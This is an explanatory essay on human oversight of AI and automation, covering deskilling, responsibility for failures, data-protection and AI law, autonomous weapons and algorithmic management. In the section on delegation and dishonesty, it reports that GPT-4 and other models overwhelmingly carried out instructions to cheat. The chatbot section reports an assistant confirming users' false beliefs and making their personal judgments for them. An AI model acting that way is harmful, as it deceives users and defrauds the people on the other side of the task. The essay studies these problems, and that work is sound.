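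More practice might not have been enough to save the aircraft. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the other readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the warning could start again. The computers had also detected conflicting airspeeds but displayed no message to alert the crew. The BEA investigators therefore recommended changes to the cockpit as well as regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

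### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

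Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

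This was an observational study in which the clinics used the date to decide which patients had AI, so patients from one season may not be comparable with those from the next. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, a different mix of patients and other changes over time as possible explanations for the drop in the rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

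Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without AI after it was introduced. They may have become less watchful because they were used to the software marking what they should look at. That would be a different problem from the one Bainbridge described, and perhaps easier to reverse. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

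The strongest evidence against lasting skill loss comes from a study in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

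| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, and the data make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often.

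Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used such software, which is consistent with reduced watchfulness. A decline that affected only polyps smaller than 5 millimetres would not have shown up in the Norwegian study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team also cites, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

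These studies provide little evidence about people who never learned the skill unaided. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI from the start with doctors who had trained conventionally. They report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between individuals.

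Colonoscopy software may also be unusually good for learners, because the doctor still has to steer the camera, look at the screen and judge what the software marks. A trainee whose program writes the whole diagnosis gets much less practice. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who follow a computer's advice and so never have to work out what to do.

### Asking a chatbot what to believe and do

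People also hand over decisions that are nobody's job, such as whether to leave a partner. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. AI models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

- **Beliefs:** the assistant may give the user a false picture of reality, for instance by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
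- **Value judgments:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Actions:** the user has the assistant make personal decisions or write every word of a message to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people hold 100 million chatbot conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each occurred in somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

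The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Users who had apparently acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs gave below-average ratings, and often said they regretted it. But users who had apparently come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

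Developers use such feedback in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a program that scores answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged risky ones. That is better than the users' ratings might suggest, but training with this program would not correct the problem.

Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the study covers only its assistant, Claude. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a person's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they could seldom tell what users did next or whether those users could have managed alone. Some clearly felt they couldn't, and asked whether to shower or eat first. But someone who sends a message Claude wrote may be able to write one themselves. The study is therefore better evidence that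 people hand over personal decisions than that they have lost the ability to make them.

### Learning from outcomes

To learn when to rely on a machine, people need to know whether its answers were right, and a thumbs-up records only whether the user liked them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most experiments don't give people this chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included any conditions with such feedback.

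The table compares the team with the better of the two, again using Hedges' g, so a positive figure means the team beat both.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations may help people only if they can learn which explanations accompany right answers. Berger and colleagues say that feedback should be accurate and prompt, and that people also need to see features of a case that help predict the answer. They call the evidence tentative. The two positive figures could each be due to chance, and the one for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons. No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

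In three studies with detailed data, participants who had useful signals learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were. That improves the joint result, but it could leave them less practised at judging for themselves. An employer who wants good joint results and staff who can still work without the machine should tell staff how their own unaided answers turned out, as well as the machine's.

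### What it costs to stay in practice

The simplest remedy is regular work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where the machine improves results, working without it makes some results worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic with that gain switched the AI off for 200 of every 1,000 patients, its doctors would find adenomas in about 16 fewer people. The reduction would be much smaller for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with AI than without it.

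Doctors who read X-rays can practise at less risk to patients by judging cases before they see the machine's answers. They already get some practice if they judge the auditor's random sample this way. They can then use the machine's answers to catch what they missed, so the practice takes time but need not reduce accuracy.

Simulators let people practise without putting patients or passengers at risk. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic and therefore expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies too. The Air France investigators found that pilots in a simulator more or less know which failures to expect, so they never experience the shock of a real one. Instructors can reduce this problem by not announcing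 the exercise. In office work, a simulator can be a folder of old cases with known outcomes. Deciding 20 such claims a month, at six minutes each, takes an adjuster two hours, and her score shows whether she can still do the job.

Rotation spreads unaided practice among staff. If a hospital has 12 radiologists and two of them work without AI at any time, each gets two months of unaided work a year. The hospital loses some speed, and most of its radiologists may still be out of practice on the day the system fails. It could instead have the same two radiologists always work without AI, which requires less retraining, but those two couldn't do the work of 12 if the system failed. The colonoscopy studies don't show how often someone must work unaided to keep a skill, so the hospital would have to test its radiologists' unaided accuracy and adjust the schedule.

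Feedback on outcomes is easy to get when the outcome is checked anyway, as when a laboratory examines a growth that a doctor has removed. In other cases it can be slow or impossible to get. A breast clinic may not learn for two years that it missed a cancer, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. An insurer could get feedback by paying investigators to look closely at a random sample of claims, including some that nobody suspects.

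Sometimes it is better to remove the need for human skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure leaves only seconds to react, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Pilots need skills that the staff of a bottling line may not need, because an aircraft can't simply stop in flight.

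### Which skills people can let go

Practice takes time that people could spend learning something else, so nobody should try to keep every skill. Most adults can reasonably let mental arithmetic fade. A shopper who doubts a bill can add it up on a phone, borrow another phone or ask a friend, and the shop can refund a mistake. A rough sense of numbers still helps, since someone who expects to pay about 40 euros will notice a bill for 400.

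Losing a skill to a machine is safe when somebody else can check the machine or do its work. Sharma and colleagues give navigation as an example of a harmless loss, because people who can no longer steer by the stars have gained satellite navigation and are no less in charge of where they go. That is right for a driver, who can read road signs or ask the way. A ship's crew in mid-ocean needs to be more careful. With a second satellite receiver, the crew can tell that the first is broken, but they may not detect a false signal, because both receivers depend on the same satellites. Someone on board should be able to find the ship's position by another method.

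The check or replacement also has to arrive in time. On flight 447, only the pilots on board were in a position to recover the plane from its stall, even though thousands of others had the skill. A clinic whose colonoscopy software fails can usually postpone an examination or send the patient to another hospital, so not every doctor there needs to be excellent without the software. This no longer works if every hospital in the region has let the same skill decline, which a single clinic cannot detect from its own records.

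One doctor's loss of skill may therefore be acceptable to the hospital and still disqualify that doctor from reviewing the software's results. If three colleagues can read scans unaided, the hospital can still do without the software, but it should not count the approval of the doctor who can't as a safeguard against the software's errors.

The case for staying in practice is clearest for decisions that depend on personal values. A friend can check whether a message to a partner is kind or well written, and another chatbot can write a different one, but neither can establish whether the sender wants to stay in the relationship. Someone who regularly lets an assistant settle such questions has no expert to turn to.

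An organisation can test whether it could still work without its software by naming the people who would take over if the software failed and having them do the work for a day. It should choose a quiet day, warn customers about delays and postpone anything dangerous. If the named people have left, or can handle only 30 of the day's 300 cases, the organisation depends on the software more than it thought. It can then train more people, arrange a second supplier, or decide which 30 cases matter most.

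## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

An organisation that has named people to take over from its software also has to name people to answer for the software's mistakes while it is running. Otherwise the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the machine when it failed.

### Blame for a crash in Arizona

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators switched off pumps that were cooling an overheating reactor, and newspapers reported "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect one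 wrongly indicated that there was plenty.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The day after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. In May federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car would probably have stopped in time if that braking had been on.

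| | What they could control | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The safety driver | Watching the road and braking | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation |
| Uber's engineers | How the software recognised people and when it could brake | No charges |
| Uber's managers | How many people sat in the car, for how long, and who checked on them | Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which settled with the victim's family |

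The driver deserved some of the blame. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, which she could have put away. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to deal with drivers whose attention drifted. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so a manager who asks someone to do it for a whole shift should expect lapses. Punishing the driver did nothing to fix the braking or the software, which she had never controlled.

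Operators aren't always blamed. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen showed technicians that the dose had not been delivered, so they could not see the fault, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. An organisation can prepare for that period by recording, before a system is put into use, who can change each part of it.

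### Two conditions for human control

How much control must a person have before it is fair to hold them responsible? Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the debate on weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it was. Being present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls little that matters. The paper proposes two conditions, both of them necessary:

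- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would act differently if those reasons or the facts were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give good results without tracking the right reasons. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it well, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so the program would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

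Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, an engineer or manager can be responsible for an accident that happens months after their last decision about the system.

In Tempe the tracking condition failed. Anyone would brake for a person in the road, whether or not she was pushing a bicycle, but the software did not respond to that reason. It did respond to Uber's aim of preventing erratic driving, for which the company had restricted emergency braking. The condition therefore depends on someone having decided which reasons take priority. That decision is easy when the choice is between a life and a smooth ride, but it would be much harder for a parole board.

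Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on what people at Uber knew. The driver must have known that others would hold her responsible, but she was badly placed to know which objects the software would fail to recognise. The engineers could know that, but may have thought of emergencies as the driver's job. If so, no one had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and nobody had the control that responsibility requires. If a manager approved the test knowing that the software could not brake hard and that one bored person was the only backup, the accident traces to that manager as well as to the driver.

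The conditions don't determine how to divide responsibility among several people who meet them. They are more useful before an accident, when a company can ask who knows how its system fails and who expects to answer for its failures. If a bank's software team knows how the system fails but its lending manager expects to answer for the failures, the bank can give the manager the test results and the power to switch the system off. Another option is to change the environment in which a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

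### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People may also find it easier to do wrong through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one US cent for each spot reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and one who reported ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

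| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Machine: people specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine: people chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Machine: people set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

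Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a person has to spell out. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" states the lie, whereas a person can turn a dial towards profit without saying how to get it. The scoring may exaggerate the dial's effect, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. The sums were tiny, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many managers would cheat for larger sums.

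In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a machine. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to follow instructions. GPT-4 and three other models of the time overwhelmingly complied. Prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective was a strongly worded ban written for the particular task. Newer models may refuse more often.

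An insurance manager who would never write "refuse valid claims from people who seem unlikely to appeal" might therefore tell an agent to minimise payouts and get much the same result. A human adjuster given that instruction might object, or at least ask what it meant. An insurer that replaces the adjuster with an agent loses that chance of an objection. The insurer should record the goals people give its agents, test what the agents do to meet them, and hold the person who set a goal responsible for results they could have foreseen.

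### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, limits decisions that machines make alone. To see whether its Article 22 protects the baker who asked for a loan, one can take the rule in steps:

1. Did the bank decide solely by automated means, using data about her?
2. Does the decision affect her legally, or in a similarly significant way? A refused loan normally does.
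3. If both answers are yes, the bank may decide this way only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.
4. If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can still demand that a person intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because a bank can say that a loan officer made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA explained its methods only in general terms and said that lenders made the decisions. A German court found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated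 decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Without this ruling, the woman would have had nobody to question, because the lender that refused the loan couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made the refusal. The judgment works against a moral crumple zone by placing duties on the company that built the score as well as on whoever applied it. It does not ban credit scores, and a national law may authorise them. The court seriously doubted that the German provision was good enough, but left that decision to the German judges.

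The court set no figure for "strongly". If a bank's officers refuse 194 of 200 applicants with low scores, they are probably drawing strongly on the score. If they refuse 120 after reading the files, the bank has a better case that they are not. Auditors' measures of how much a machine's advice changes people's answers would be useful evidence.

Data regulators also expect more of a reviewer than an officer with 48 seconds for each case can do. According to LexBlog's summary of guidance from the British regulator and its European counterparts, a decision counts as more than automated only if the reviewer actively checks the recommendation, considers all the available input data, weighs and interprets the result, and takes account of additional factors.

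But a company that can pass off weak review as real gains a legal advantage. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report on the British version of these rules, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a protection that the law may require. If software alone refuses the baker, she can have a person look at her case. But if an officer has already approved the refusal without reading the file, the bank may claim that Article 22 doesn't apply, and she may lose that right. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* calls this a loophole and argues that such reviewers take on responsibility without any power.

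### What the AI Act demands of overseers

The EU's AI Act does not wait for someone to complain about a decision. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
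- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026) is therefore a little harsh in complaining, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. But the Act does not limit how many cases overseers review in an hour or set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

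The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is especially weak. *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (Alibašić, 2026) cites research in which awareness alone did not counteract the bias, and the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also missed many planted errors. A supplier could technically meet this duty with an on-screen warning that helps no one catch an error.

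The EU has also postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, and a separate directive gives some platform workers further rights.

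### Britain and the "mere presence" of a human

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU. According to Shoosmiths' account of the law as of January 2026, people have the same basic rights to human intervention, to express their views and to contest a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules, which let organisations make more decisions by machine alone if they tell people about them and preserve those rights. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as medical records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so which decisions the rules cover depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

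The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, took up that question in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

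The committee also says that powerful developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, a small employer might buy hiring software under a contract that makes the employer liable for any discrimination. The employer can't inspect or retrain the model, so a whole company can end up as the crumple zone, blamed for a system it doesn't control. The committee wants responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent the harm. Often that will be more than one party, because the supplier controls the model but only the employer decides how many applications a manager has to read in a day.

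*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's proposed AI Bill. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Everyone in the supply chain would have a duty to look for risks, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Organisations would have to say when they use AI in decisions with significant effects, and explain what they use it for. Article 22 does little for someone who doesn't know that software was involved, so of these measures, the disclosure rule may be the most helpful to people like the rejected job applicants. The proposals are not yet law, and ministers can reject them.

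### Should the law rely on overseers?

These laws all assume that oversight can protect people if the overseer does the job properly. The scholar Ben Green questioned that in a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which Crick also discusses. Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight rules let governments use flawed or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
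2. People can't reliably do what these rules expect of them.
3. So the rules make such algorithms look acceptable without making them safe, and help agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For example, a welfare office that wanted software to flag fraud might have to plant errors in a trial and publish the share its staff caught.

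The evidence on reviewers mostly supports the second premise. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, but the doctors who diagnosed bowel growths corrected their AI often enough to outperform it. Green's proposal is compatible with both results, because an agency whose reviewers do well could prove it.

A different weakness of the proposal is that it tests only the new system, not the old one. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers predicted almost nothing, yet they would have kept their jobs while a better formula waited for approval. An agency should also have to publish how often its current staff are wrong. If the algorithm and its overseers together do better than the current staff, the public has a good reason to accept the new system, even when the overseers add little.

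Some writers have replied to Green that people in automated systems are useful for more than catching errors. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues (2023), who list several roles, including justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. A benefits officer who rarely spots the software's mistakes may still be able to explain a refusal and listen to the claimant. That is a good reason to employ the officer and to specify in law which role the officer is meant to fill, but it doesn't make the officer's signature a safeguard against errors.

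Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the design of the system. A judge or a doctor learns to recognise a bad recommendation partly by arguing with colleagues, and may consult them less when software presents its recommendations as certain. Banks also wants users to work with developers and with the people their decisions affect. A hospital could easily have its doctors meet once a month to discuss cases where they overrode the AI, but Banks does not test whether such meetings would help them catch more errors.

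Others want to regulate the arrangement between person and machine instead of the machine alone. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, would place each arrangement on three scales: who has authority over the decision, how independently the machine works, and who is accountable. Stricter rules would apply once an arrangement crossed certain thresholds on a scale. This suits systems that change gradually, such as One New Zealand's marketing agents, which began by drafting content and moved on to running campaigns. Engin acknowledges that there are no well-tested measures for the three scales yet.

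Alibašić proposes standards that a company could apply more directly. They come in three layers:

- **Technical:** how the machine presents its output to people, including how uncertain it is.
- **Procedural:** which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, and when someone must refer a case upwards.
- **Accountability:** who answers for which part of the decision.

The framework is mainly for arrangements in which a person and a machine assess a case separately or build a decision together. When the machine advises and a person decides, which is the most common arrangement, the framework applies only if the advice substantially shapes the decision. Many companies would therefore have to measure their software's influence to find out whether the standards covered them, and it would be simpler to cover them all. Alibašić has not tested the framework in a working organisation, and the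 default settings are proposals for each organisation to adjust.

### Who controls an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has launched it. Some writers hold that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that a commander can control a weapon that acts alone if its abilities suit the place where it is used. They thought the systems of 2018 lacked the abilities needed on an ordinary battlefield, where a weapon must tell civilians from fighters and judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

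A commander who sends a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters over an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes can foresee almost everything it might hit. If the same weapon circles a city for three days, it may find a transmitter parked beside a school, and nobody will have decided whether to attack it there. Human control may depend more on limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target than on having a person approve each shot.

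The tracing condition also sets requirements for the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A signed form doesn't prove that the general understood any of this. Control also doesn't make an attack lawful, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare civilians may meet both conditions and still be guilty of a crime.

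Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

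The conference decides by consensus, so a few states were enough to prevent it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says the attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American as well as Russian opposition.

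The governments agreed that experts should draw up rules over the next two years, The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The experts must work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block strong wording. The decision does not ban any weapons or place new duties on commanders, although the existing laws of war still apply.

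Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would not need permission from Russia or the United States, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and those two have not joined either of the earlier treaties.

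## When the machine gives people their instructions

Operators, reviewers and commanders have at least formal authority over a machine. Many workers, by contrast, take instructions from software over which they have no authority. If they cannot in practice refuse those instructions or get anyone to change them, they are plainly subordinate to the software. Somebody at the company can usually change it, so the workers' subordination depends largely on whether they can reach that person.

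### How software manages a warehouse

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) takes this definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Amazon's warehouses are among the best-documented examples. For someone who picks items from the shelves, the process runs roughly as follows:

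1. **Assigning:** A handheld scanner shows the next item and where to find it.
2. **Timing:** Every scan records the time. In 2023 France's data protection regulator found that Amazon's French warehouses logged any pause in scanning of ten minutes or more, and also pauses of between one and ten minutes.
3. **Rating:** The software calculates each worker's rate and compares it with a target.
4. **Paying:** Warehouse staff mostly earn an hourly wage, so their rate has little direct effect on their pay. Delivery and taxi apps go further and set the price of each job.
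5. **Dismissing:** In documents that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

Suppose a warehouse picker has a target of 100 items an hour and picks 760 in an eight-hour shift. Her rate is 95, so she has missed the target. But a fallen pallet blocked her aisle for 24 minutes, and she picked 100 an hour for the rest of the shift. The scanner records those 24 minutes as idle time, and unless a supervisor can correct the record, she gets a warning for something she couldn't help.

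The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and reported in 2025 that 90 per cent of American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include fairly modest tools, such as software that draws up rotas, so they don't show how many firms use software to dismiss people. More than a quarter of the managers were concerned that it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision, and about as many said they could not easily follow the tools' logic.

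The practice is most complete on platforms, companies that use an app to match workers with customers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million, which was originally an official projection for 2025. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire these workers, give them tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The approach has since spread from food delivery and taxis to cleaning, care work and translation.

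### Following a robot through smoke

Workers follow software partly because they need the job, but people may also defer to machines that have no power over them. In a 2016 Georgia Tech experiment, a robot labelled as an emergency guide led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. While each person filled in a survey there, the researchers released artificial smoke in the hallway. All 26 followed the robot towards an exit at the back of the building, although they could have left by the marked door they had come in through. Half of them had just seen the robot take a roundabout route to the meeting room.

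Nextgov's *Can You Trust a Robot?* reports that about 85 per cent of them said they would follow the robot in a future emergency. It also describes a test in which the robot guiding five people spun repeatedly in place and lost its lights. Four of them followed it anyway, though all five later called it a bad guide. The fifth noticed an exit sign and followed that.

The study is weaker evidence about machines than it appears, because no group had a human guide. People in a smoky corridor might follow anyone in a fire warden's vest, and the researchers noted that people often show poor judgment in emergencies. Still, an employer can't assume that staff who have recently seen a machine fail will ignore its instructions.

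An older experiment tested whether people defer more to a robot if they think it outranks them. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students collected parts for about 20 minutes with a partner called Chip. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or a robot in a metal box. Written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate, which made nine combinations. An operator secretly controlled both robots and spoke for them. The researchers counted how often students consulted Chip when something went wrong, such as a drawer with too few parts, and then asked who deserved the credit and the blame.

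| How the instructions described the robot | Reliance on it (out of 5) | Credit given to it (out of 7) | Blame given to it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.47 | 3.13 |

Students relied on a robot supervisor no more than on other robots, but they gave it less credit and more blame. They felt more responsible for the task with the metal robot than with the one that looked like a person, and most responsible when the metal robot was their subordinate.

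Part of the blame may reflect what students think of bosses in general, since they also tended to blame the man more when he was the supervisor, a pattern Hinds and colleagues compare to the *Dilbert* cartoons. The robot's rank was also little more than a label, because the student read out the list of parts and Chip said where to find them no matter which of them was supposed to be in charge. A robot that could cut the students' pay might have got much more obedience, and perhaps even more blame.

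### An AI manager in San Francisco

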